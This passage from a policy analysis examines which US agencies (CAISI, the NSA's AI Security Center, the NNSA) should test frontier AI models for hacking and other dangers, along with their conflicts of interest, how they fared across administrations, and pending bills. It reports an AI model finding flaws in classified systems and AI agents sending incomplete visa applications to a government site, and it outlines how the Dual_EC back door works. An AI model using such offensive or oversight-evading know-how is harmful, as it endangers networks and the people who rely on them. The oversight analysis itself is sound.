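The institute also explained the test's weaknesses. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

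An outsider can use this information to judge how reliable and relevant the result is. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate on that network could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A bank's security chief could see that the danger was real but that the test didn't represent her own network. If the NSA designated the same model as a covered frontier model and said nothing else, she would know only that it had crossed a secret threshold.

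The report gave attackers much less. They learned that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, which Anthropic had already announced, but the institute didn't give them a working exploit or the commands the model had used.

This was a fairly easy case, however, because the institute used a network built for testing rather than an intelligence agency's secret methods, and its findings supported what Anthropic was already saying about its model. A harder case would be a finding that the developer or the government wanted to hide. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek are not such a case, because DeepSeek's models were open and the US government was happy to criticize them. OpenAI let METR publish an embarrassing account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, but only after the break-in was public knowledge.

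Published scores can't replace inspection either. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only the final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way. A member of the public who reads only the score can miss it too. Someone independent of the testers needs to see the transcripts, and when those are classified, that person will have to be an inspector general or a cleared congressional staffer.

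Jake Taylor, who established CAISI, argues for more openness than this in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He wants consistent checks against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret, which would let independent researchers repeat a test and find its mistakes. Public benchmarks would work well for checking whether an agent follows instructions, but poorly for nuclear design or for attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed. For those, an agency could publish its scoring rules and a few harmless sample tasks while keeping the real questions secret.

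De Mooy proposes minimum reporting requirements that even the NSA could meet. The agency would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress would get an unclassified summary, and the public would get prompt notice, with a reason, whenever a review led to restrictions on a model. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could cause the program to expire unless Congress renewed it.

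With so few leading developers, even a yearly total could reveal which company had a bad result. The NSA could reduce that risk by publishing a result only after the model was on sale and its flaws were repaired. Section 6 wouldn't prevent these disclosures, but the NSA could stop making them at any time unless Congress wrote the reporting duty into law and stated clearly that it applies despite section 6.

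## Can an agency that uses AI for attack also judge it?

The NSA is well qualified to judge how good a model is at hacking, but it shouldn't decide alone what happens to the results. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it can use the same abilities that make a model dangerous in other people's hands. The government has faced similar conflicts before, in computer security and nuclear power, and both times its first remedy was too weak.

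### What the NSA stands to gain

Suppose the NSA tests Heron, the imaginary model, and finds it better than any rival at breaking into networks. The agency's own hackers would want to use it. The NSA director would then be deciding whether a tool his own staff want is a covered frontier model.

Heron's discoveries would be valuable too. It might find an unknown flaw in a router that banks in Ohio and ministries in Tehran both use. Telling the manufacturer would make the banks safer, but the NSA would lose a way into the ministries. If the NSA kept quiet, it could go on spying, but a criminal who found the same flaw could rob the banks.

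The NSA could also benefit from a delay in Heron's release, because foreign networks that defenders could repair with Heron would stay vulnerable for longer. American hospitals and utilities would also have to wait for a tool they could use to protect themselves. The NSA has no power to delay the release, but its advice could sway the developer or the Commerce Department.

These interests push the test result in different directions. An agency that wants early access has a reason to score Heron highly, because designation opens the 30-day window. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, which might make it slower to complain about other faults. If the NSA always exaggerated, outsiders could discount its scores, but they can't correct for a bias whose direction they don't know.

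An agency director may believe in good faith that spying on Tehran protects Americans more than fixing a router flaw would, and he may be right. But he hears every day from the people who do the spying and rarely from those the flaw leaves exposed, such as a bank in Ohio. CAISI, a civilian tester, also has a conflict because its mandate includes promoting American AI, but it does not break into networks.

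### How the government decides whether to reveal a flaw

The government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for cases like the router. It published the current rules in November 2017, after critics alleged that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government was withholding, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017).

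An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to agree or object. If they can't agree, the decision goes to a review board that includes the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, and civilian departments such as Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. If the board can't reach consensus, it votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. When the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

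Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended this compromise in a 2017 White House post, arguing that the government needed to preserve some capabilities against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected. Joyce had previously run the NSA's hacking unit, so he knew how useful a secret flaw could be. His argument is reasonable, because an intelligence agency that disclosed every flaw it found would find it much harder to spy on a foreign government with good defenses.

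The best-known failure came before the government published those rules. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organizations hadn't installed it by May, when attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals across England. An agency that keeps a flaw secret also has to protect its tools for exploiting that flaw from theft.

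The process still has several weaknesses. The NSA, which perhaps has the most to lose from disclosure, runs the secretariat. Agreements with outside partners can keep a flaw from reaching the board. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a terrorist's iPhone but didn't submit the flaw for review, saying it hadn't bought the technical details. And because the process is presidential policy, a president can change it without Congress.

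Outsiders also have little evidence of how well it works. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how dangerous the other 9 percent were, or how long the agency used the disclosed flaws before disclosing them. In a report to Congress, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but the public version left out how many it had kept.

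### Why AI strains the process

The review board normally meets once a month, which is suitable when flaws are scarce. Anthropic's Mythos models have found them in large numbers. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 flaws, including 1,587 serious ones that held up when checked. Volunteers and companies had repaired only 75 by May 22, 2026. The figures come from Anthropic, which didn't release the raw data.

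If government testers found that many flaws in a year, and the agencies disagreed about only 1 percent of them, the board would have about 19 disputes to settle at every meeting. It could approve disclosure of whole categories at once, but then it would no longer weigh each flaw. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the volume of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process for keeping them secret.

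AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, which depends on nobody else finding them. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders would rediscover about 6 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. If AI raised the rate to 10 percent a month, a flaw's chance of staying secret for a year would fall from 94 percent to about 28 percent.

Nobody has measured the current rate, but there are signs that it has risen. Security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. A shop's website is easier to examine than the systems intelligence agencies usually target, so the example may overstate the problem for the NSA.

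The NSA may also lose less by disclosing flaws than it seems to. After researchers announced severe flaws in the web programming language PHP in October 2026, American organizations repaired more than a quarter of the exposed services within a week, compared with 4 percent in China. In *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, Che uses these figures to argue that security now depends more on fixing flaws than on finding them. The figures also imply that a spy agency could often keep using a flaw abroad for weeks after helping people at home fix it.

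The clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026, now named Gold Eagle, offers a faster way to get software flaws fixed. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle's staff collect reports of flaws found by AI, check them, remove duplicates and alert the companies that can fix them. But it isn't publicly clear whether a flaw that NSA testers find with Heron would go straight to Gold Eagle or to the review board first. Heron's developer could avoid the question by requiring testers, as a condition of access, to report every flaw to the company that makes the affected software.

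Neither route clearly covers what testers learn about the model itself. If they discovered a way of prompting Heron that made it a much better hacker, they could either tell the developer, who might block it, or keep it for their colleagues to use. A lawyer could argue that such a prompting method counts as a flaw under the 2017 rules, but the officials who wrote those rules had ordinary software in mind.

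### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

Most of the evidence about how the NSA uses frontier models comes from unnamed officials and concerns one model, Mythos. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. The official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

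The difference between these accounts is large, because an attacker who finds a flaw must still reach the system, exploit the flaw and get past any other defenses. Many classified networks have no connection to the internet, which makes them harder to reach. Neither the official nor Warner explained how much access the testers gave Mythos at the start. The official's version is safer to rely on, because Warner was passing on someone else's remark in a brief aside. Even according to that version, a model found weaknesses in systems the NSA is responsible for protecting.

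Reports on the use of AI for attack are vaguer. In April, sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, but it was unclear how (*Scoop*, 2026). Most other organizations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. The NSA began the same way and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's products, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

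Current and former officials later told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks. They also said, according to Defense One, that the agency was evaluating how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The Financial Times reported that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive operations, and that about six Anthropic engineers were at the agency to adapt the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* notes that it isn't clear whether those engineers take part in active operations.

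The NSA hasn't publicly confirmed any of this. Studying a foreign network's weaknesses is also different from breaking into it, though it's hard to see why the agency would study them if it had ruled out breaking in.

Cyber Command has been more open about its plans. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, is responsible for bringing AI into offensive and defensive operations. He told Axios that if the command trained a model "to go hack an entire country", the command would account for hospitals and schools beforehand and wouldn't let such a tool run without human oversight. His commander, General Rudd, also designates covered frontier models.

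There is some evidence that the government's own needs have affected other people's access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organizations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, an administration official confirmed to Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*. The main reason was security. But some officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

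That second worry comes from a single unnamed person, and nobody reported that the NSA was behind the objection. Still, it shows how the conflict could arise just because a government customer doesn't want to share a scarce service, even without any plan to keep rivals weak. That same month, the NSA had access to Mythos while CISA, a purely defensive agency, did not.

### When the NSA helped set civilian standards

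In 1983 a center at the NSA published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for judging whether a computer system was secure. Evaluators graded products from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for products whose makers had mathematically analyzed the security of the design. The book gave manufacturers and buyers common terms for describing security, and the NSA had the experts to apply the criteria.

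But the criteria reflected military priorities. They dealt mainly with keeping secrets from people without clearance, while a bank cares at least as much about stopping someone from altering its records. Evaluations were also slow. Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in 1995, after Microsoft had released the next version, and the rating applied only to a computer with no network connection. A frontier model could likewise become obsolete before its testers finish.

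In 1984 President Reagan extended the NSA's role to civilian systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. Officials later visited companies that ran commercial databases to ask about their foreign users, which alarmed the industry and Congress. Congress responded by passing the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the agency now called NIST responsible for setting security standards for civilian government computers, with technical advice from the NSA.

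The law gave NIST the authority but not enough people to use it. NIST had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA, and in 1989 the two agencies set up a joint working group with equal numbers from each. Critics complained that this gave back to the NSA much of the power Congress had just moved to NIST.

The worst result was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST approved in 2006. Anyone who can predict the random numbers used in encryption can often work out the secret keys. The NSA had supplied the method, including two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve.

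The generator starts from a secret number, s. It calculates the point sQ and publishes most of one coordinate as its random output, then calculates sP to get its next secret number. If whoever chose P and Q knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can take an output and try all 65,536 possible values of the 16 bits that the generator left out. For the correct value, multiplying the point by d gives dsQ, which equals sP. They then have the next secret number and can predict everything that follows, which is impractical without d.

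Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possible back door in 2007, but NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened it, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST then told people to stop using the method and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. The evidence is strong but incomplete, because the NSA hasn't admitted to planting a back door and nobody has published d.

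Other attackers exploited the same design. Juniper Networks had used the method in its firewalls with its own point Q, and in 2012 intruders secretly replaced that point with one of theirs. This probably let them decrypt traffic from Juniper's customers.

After the scandal, outside experts advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. This is the most useful lesson for AI, because if CAISI put its name on an NSA benchmark it couldn't check, the benchmark would falsely appear independent.

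An inaccurate score for Heron would mislead people about only one model, whereas a back door in a standard spreads to every product that uses the standard. But an error or a deliberate distortion in a classified benchmark might last longer. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in the standard because NIST had published the method, and nobody outside the government can check a classified benchmark that way.

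### What happened to the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, which also made nuclear weapons, to encourage private nuclear power and regulate its safety. Combining these jobs made sense at first because almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the commission or its laboratories.

The commission tried to limit the conflict in 1961 by putting its regulatory staff under a separate director. The director still answered to the commissioners who were promoting the industry, and another division, whose priority was a new type of reactor, controlled the money for safety research. When small experiments around 1970 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core, the commission issued temporary rules and continued to license plants. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts said they doubted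 the rules were adequate.

Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department. But the new regulator inherited most of its staff and habits from the old one. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the regulator still wasn't giving safety enough priority.

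The NSA is a poor match for the old commission. It isn't trying to build up the AI industry, and it has no power to grant or deny licenses for models. The commission was biased toward approving reactors, while the NSA might prefer that others get a powerful model later. The Energy Department is a closer match, because its Genesis Mission promotes the use of AI and it descends from the half of the commission that promoted nuclear power. Making it the general tester of AI models would combine jobs that Congress once separated.

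Another difference is that by 1974 the country had enough nuclear engineers to staff a separate regulator. AI companies and security firms employ many skilled hackers, but few people outside the intelligence agencies know how a foreign government attacks a classified network. A new civilian tester would have to rely on those agencies for some of that knowledge for years.

### Can the conflict be contained?

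The best defense of the NSA's role is that people who attack networks know things that other testers don't. In the 1970s the agency advised on DES, a civilian encryption standard designed by IBM, and its expertise made the standard stronger. The NSA and IBM both knew of a method of attack that academics didn't publish until around 1990, and the finished cipher resisted it. But the NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a short key, probably to serve its own interests, and this made DES weaker. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke DES in under three days by trying the possible keys.

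That history supports having NSA hackers design attacks and assess the results, but not letting the agency decide how to act on them.

The agency's defenders can also argue that its own networks need the same repairs as everyone else's. In November 2026 an internal NSA communications system failed. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency had been applying patches for a vulnerability that researchers found with heavy help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). In October the NSA had also warned the public about the PHP flaws, telling organizations that couldn't repair their websites immediately to take them offline, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*.

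These examples show that the NSA takes defense seriously, but they don't show how it treats flaws it could keep for itself, because other people had already found both flaws. Its interests match the public's most closely when American agencies and their adversaries use the same software. They diverge when a foreign ministry and an American water company depend on the flawed product but the Pentagon doesn't. The NSA can also protect its own computers from a secret flaw by changing their settings, without telling anyone why.

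The remaining reply is that separate chains of command can keep the testers honest. A review group appointed by President Obama recommended in 2013 that the NSA's defensive side become a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its main offensive and defensive branches, although it created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. Britain also keeps its cyber defense agency inside an intelligence service.

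Rudd's planned reorganization could separate the functions again. It would create five new organizations, each with its own director, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity, according to *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’*, in which China's state-run Global Times relays the Washington Post's reporting. If the AI Security Center moved to the AI organization, its testers might end up closer to the people who use models for spying. Wherever the center goes, both directors would still report to Rudd, much as the nuclear regulators once reported to the commissioners.

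Separation would mean more if the testers could send their results to someone outside the NSA without the director's permission. The government could also reverse the default, so that every flaw found while testing a commercial model went to the software's maker within, say, 30 days unless the review board voted to keep it secret. The NSA could still argue for secrecy, but it would have to persuade departments that don't do the spying. This would require another agency to run the secretariat and the board to meet more than once a month.

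## Would the arrangement survive a change of government?

The testing bodies would probably survive a change of government, but their instructions might not. When Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025, every American body that tested frontier models stayed open, in both civilian and security agencies. Biden's directives to those bodies didn't last. CAISI changed far more than the NSA's center or the NNSA, although most of its upheaval came more than a year later, when Trump was still president.

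### Before and after January 2025

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, on his first day back in office. Biden had signed it on October 30, 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Nothing else in Biden's arrangement required companies to share test results, so that requirement ended with the order.

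Some work continued after the order ended. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) notes that Biden had also put the Energy Secretary in charge of developing AI testbeds. The department still launched new testbeds in 2026 because it had its own reasons to want them.

Memorandum 25, which divided testing among the agencies, lasted until June 2026. Trump could have revoked it as easily as he revoked the order, but he left it in force for more than 16 months. It is unclear whether the agencies carried it out. The 120-day deadlines for classified hacking and nuclear tests fell on February 21, 2025, a month after Biden left office, and the deadlines for chemical and biological work came later. The agencies don't appear to have said publicly which deadlines they met.

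| Element | Body or directive | Task | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded January 20, 2025 | Developers' duty to report ended | None |
| Memorandum 25 | Replaced June 5, 2026 | Formal division of testing ended | Not publicly known |
| CAISI | Survived, renamed twice | Testing continued under a new mandate | More developer agreements, few public reports |
| AI Security Center | Survived, renamed once | Continued and grew | Public guidance; classified tests not known |
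| NNSA testing | Survived | Continued without the memorandum | A classifier for Claude; no public test results |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Survived | Continued | No public test results |

The change of government disrupted the AI Security Center least. In May 2025, four months after Trump's inauguration, it joined other American and allied agencies in publishing advice on protecting the data used to train AI. Trump's 2026 directives then added the hacking benchmark and the partnerships with developers.

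The NNSA's pilot with Anthropic was still running when Trump took office in January 2025, and the two announced their nuclear classifier that August. The TRAINS Taskforce would have been easy to drop, since Biden's officials had formed it only two months before they left. But evaluators were still using it to give feedback under the agreements CAISI signed in May 2026.

CAISI's testing survived too. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards, according to the Daily Signal. The White House's halt on publishing wasn't quite complete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, after the halt began. Officials may have exempted Chinese models because a critical report on one doesn't embarrass an American company.

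### How CAISI lost its directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director under Biden, announced her departure within weeks of the inauguration. NIST also had no permanent director at the time (Fortune, 2025), because Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year. A new administration often replaces such officials, so Kelly's exit is weak evidence about the effect of CAISI's location within government.

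A more unusual change came in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the center and he was out within days. The department said it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Hindustan Times cites a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic.

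The newspapers' version is easier to believe, even though it relies on unnamed officials. Commerce must have known about Burns's career when it chose him, since it was his main qualification. The Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk only the month before. If the newspapers are right, a civilian testing center lost its director because of a dispute over a military contract.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, though in April the department had called him the center's "next Director". NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and Commerce expected to name a permanent one within weeks. The job was still vacant almost four months later, according to the Associated Press' *Staff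 at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

By then the White House was taking over part of CAISI's management. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to The Information, which also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce.

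That arrangement soon lost one of its two managers. Cairncross left on November 19, days after technology outages disrupted air travel and banking. A person close to the White House said he was fired, while Axios reported that he left amicably, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). His permanent replacement will need Senate approval.

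A security agency wouldn't necessarily have protected its leaders better, since Trump dismissed the NSA's director in 2025. But the NSA has many senior managers beneath the director who can keep a program going. In an office as small as CAISI, moving three senior people can change what the whole office does.

### What one transition can show

The evidence that security agencies protect AI testing from politics is weak, even though the NSA gained duties while CAISI lost directors and most of its public reports.

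The security bodies had firmer legal foundations than CAISI. Congress created the NNSA by statute in 1999 and provided for the AI Security Center in the intelligence authorization act it passed in December 2024, a month before Trump took office. CAISI had no statute of its own. If Congress had written CAISI's name and duties into law, Lutnick couldn't have changed them with an announcement, even though the center would still have been in his department.

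The NNSA's testing role comes closest to showing whether a function's location matters apart from its legal basis. The agency has a statutory basis, but its assignment to test frontier models came from Biden's memorandum, and it kept describing itself as the lead tester after the memorandum was no longer in effect. This is modest evidence that housing a function in a security agency helps it survive, though it may only show that no one else has the secret information the testing requires.

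The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model further complicates the comparison. The NSA received few publicly known duties over commercial models in the first 15 months of Trump's term. Anthropic then revealed how well Mythos could find software flaws, officials became alarmed about hacking, and the NSA got its benchmark duty two months later. Any president who was worried about Mythos might have given the agency the same duty. CAISI also benefited from the alarm, signing three new developers in May. If the next frightening model is good at biology instead of hacking, officials may have no reason to turn to the NSA.

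The timing also suggests that a change of president isn't the main danger, because an institution that survives one may still suffer if the new president later changes his mind. In the first year after the inauguration, CAISI got a new name and a new mandate but kept its testing program intact. Between April and October 2026, under the same president, it lost Burns, its freedom to publish and part of its independence from the White House.

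This was only one transition. Trump's officials distrusted the language of AI safety, which put an office with "Safety" in its name at a disadvantage. A president who distrusted intelligence agencies might leave CAISI alone and cut the NSA's role instead.

### When the name stays and the purpose changes

Counting which bodies stayed open can overstate how durable the arrangement was. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new mandate he gave the institute left out the tests of autonomous behavior that Biden had requested. Someone who cared mostly about loss of control could reasonably say that the institute didn't survive, at least on paper, although someone who wanted the government to study hacking would say it did.

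The center's work on the October 2026 incident practices showed that the change was smaller in practice. Staff who understand a problem may keep working on it when their official instructions no longer mention it. This protects the work only while they stay, and the Associated Press reports that some have left.

A change of purpose would be much harder to spot at the NSA than at CAISI. A future director could raise the secret hacking threshold until the imaginary model Heron and all its rivals fell below it. The AI Security Center would keep its name, staff and benchmark, but no model would count as a covered frontier model, so the 30-day window would never open. Outsiders could not tell this apart from a year in which every model was harmless. Lutnick's changes to CAISI were visible because he published the new mandate and anyone could compare it with the old one. The NSA may therefore appear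 stable partly because of its secrecy.

Changing a legal definition can change an agency's work. When Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in September 2026, he told Kratsios to propose a new statutory definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* predicts that the proposal will affect existing laws, including the one that authorizes NIST's work on AI standards. The order suggests a broader definition than the current one. But if Congress chose one that covered only the most advanced systems, a small protein-design model could fall outside an agency's duties, even though biologists might consider it more dangerous than a general chatbot.

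### What a statute can fix

A president can cancel a predecessor's directives but can't repeal a statute. He also can't formally transfer a duty that the law gives to one department, because the president's power to reorganize agencies without new legislation lapsed in 1984. A law requiring the Energy Secretary to test frontier models would therefore keep that duty in the Energy Department until Congress changed the law.

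The law wouldn't guarantee any testing, though. In March 2025 Trump ordered his education secretary to prepare to close the Education Department, which only Congress can abolish. The department cut its staff by about half, and that November it began handing programs to other departments through interagency agreements. A testing unit could lose its staff and its work in the same way while the statute remained in force.

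A president may also decline to enforce a law against companies. On January 20, 2025, the day he rescinded Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department to hold off for 75 days on enforcing a new law against distributing TikTok. Congress had passed the law by large majorities, and the Supreme Court had upheld it three days before Trump's order. He later extended the pause several times. A developer that refused a mandatory AI test might hope for similar treatment.

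Congress can make evasion harder with specific requirements, such as a minimum number of tests each year, an unclassified count of those tests and a director with a fixed term. An administration could still break these rules, but lawmakers could then cite the missed minimum or the vacant post.

### Which agency would the bills choose?

Congress could have settled the question by law before Trump returned to office. In 2024 a Senate committee and a House committee each approved a bill to establish the civilian institute, or a center much like it, in law. At about the same time, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed a bill to create an Energy Department program. As introduced, it would have required the Energy Secretary to evaluate and reduce AI's safety and security risks, in consultation with the NSA director and several departments. It would also have set up at least eight AI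 research centers at the national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year. The Senate energy committee rewrote the bill and approved it in November 2024. All three bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The main choices since then are as follows.

| Law or proposal | Host | Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025 | NSA | The agency must maintain an AI Security Center | Law since December 2024 |
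| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Developers must take part in testing before deployment | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
| Obernolte's bill | CAISI | Puts the center's duties into law | House science committee approved it in June 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Developers must give the NSA access before release | Introduced November 2026, in committee |

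Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to supply information on request, including a model's code, weights and training data. They couldn't deploy a model without taking part in the program, but the model wouldn't have to achieve a particular result.

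The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. A very large developer might be able to afford that, so the ban on deployment matters more than the fine. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on what it learned from the tests.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the program would run until 2034, spanning the inaugurations of January 2029 and January 2033. An expiry date makes sense for technology that changes this quickly, because lawmakers would have to reconsider a program that might be out of date. But it would also make the program easier for opponents to end, because they could prevent a vote on renewal instead of finding the votes for repeal that an ordinary statutory program would require.

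The 2025 intelligence act is the only one of the four already in force, and it requires the least. It requires the NSA to develop guidance against attacks on AI systems and to promote secure AI in national security systems and defense companies. It places no duty on developers, so it has no penalty. A president who disliked testing could comply by having a few advisory papers published a year. The Senate intelligence committee has also proposed that the center run a subsidized test bed where outside researchers could study models with the companies' consent. That would be more useful to the public.

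Obernolte's bill would do most to prevent a repeat of what happened to CAISI in 2025, since a Commerce Secretary couldn't rewrite duties that Congress had set. It wouldn't by itself secure the center's staff or budget. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would put both the host and the developers' duty into law, which makes it the hardest of the three bills for a president to undo quietly. It would also lock in the NSA's conflicts of interest for as long, so its durability is an advantage only if the NSA is the right host.

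Other proposals would do less to settle which agency houses AI safety functions. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as the main enforcer. It also mentions a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. Its sponsors could still rewrite the draft completely before introducing it, so it's too early to treat it as a plan.

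The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any pending bill it hasn't passed by then will die. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but committees will have to start over. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to The Times of Israel. They may be more willing than the current leadership to impose duties on developers. But Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

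### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump has meanwhile asked a group with no basis in statute to plan the federal role. He announced the group, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026, in a social media post reproduced by Townhall (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the center that does most of the government's public work on testing AI.

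RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the group adopted a charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The last two include risks that Trump's June directives didn't assign to anyone for commercial models, so the study could lead to a clearer division of duties.

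Clayton has shown most interest in incident reporting. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He gave this as an example of why the group is considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Yet it also calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Making stronger use of existing powers would be quicker than passing a new law, but the next president could stop using them.

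Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the group lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. She is right that it has no legal backing from Congress. Even under Trump, the job of coordinating AI policy has passed from the investor David Sacks to Clayton, and a new president could let the group lapse without rescinding anything. Its recommendations might outlast the group, because its report is due at the start of February, about a month after the new Congress meets. If Clayton recommends mandatory reporting and names an agency to receive the reports, lawmakers could write both into law before Trump leaves office.

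## Can civilian and security agencies share the work?

Civilian and security agencies can share the work, but the civilian partner needs its own testers, its own money and the freedom to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to having all three. In the United States, CAISI brings the security agencies together, but the results of any joint tests don't appear to be public. Americans have also proposed or promised outside assessors. France divides the work among existing bodies.

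| Arrangement | Who holds the model | Who runs the test | Who decides what happens next | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI as convener | The developer, which lends it for testing | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | The developer | CAISI, if the White House allows it |
| Britain | The developer, which gives early access | AI Security Institute | The developer | AI Security Institute, selectively |
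| France | The developer; no early access is publicly known | Four public bodies, later with outside auditors | The developer, or a regulator where the law applies | The public bodies |
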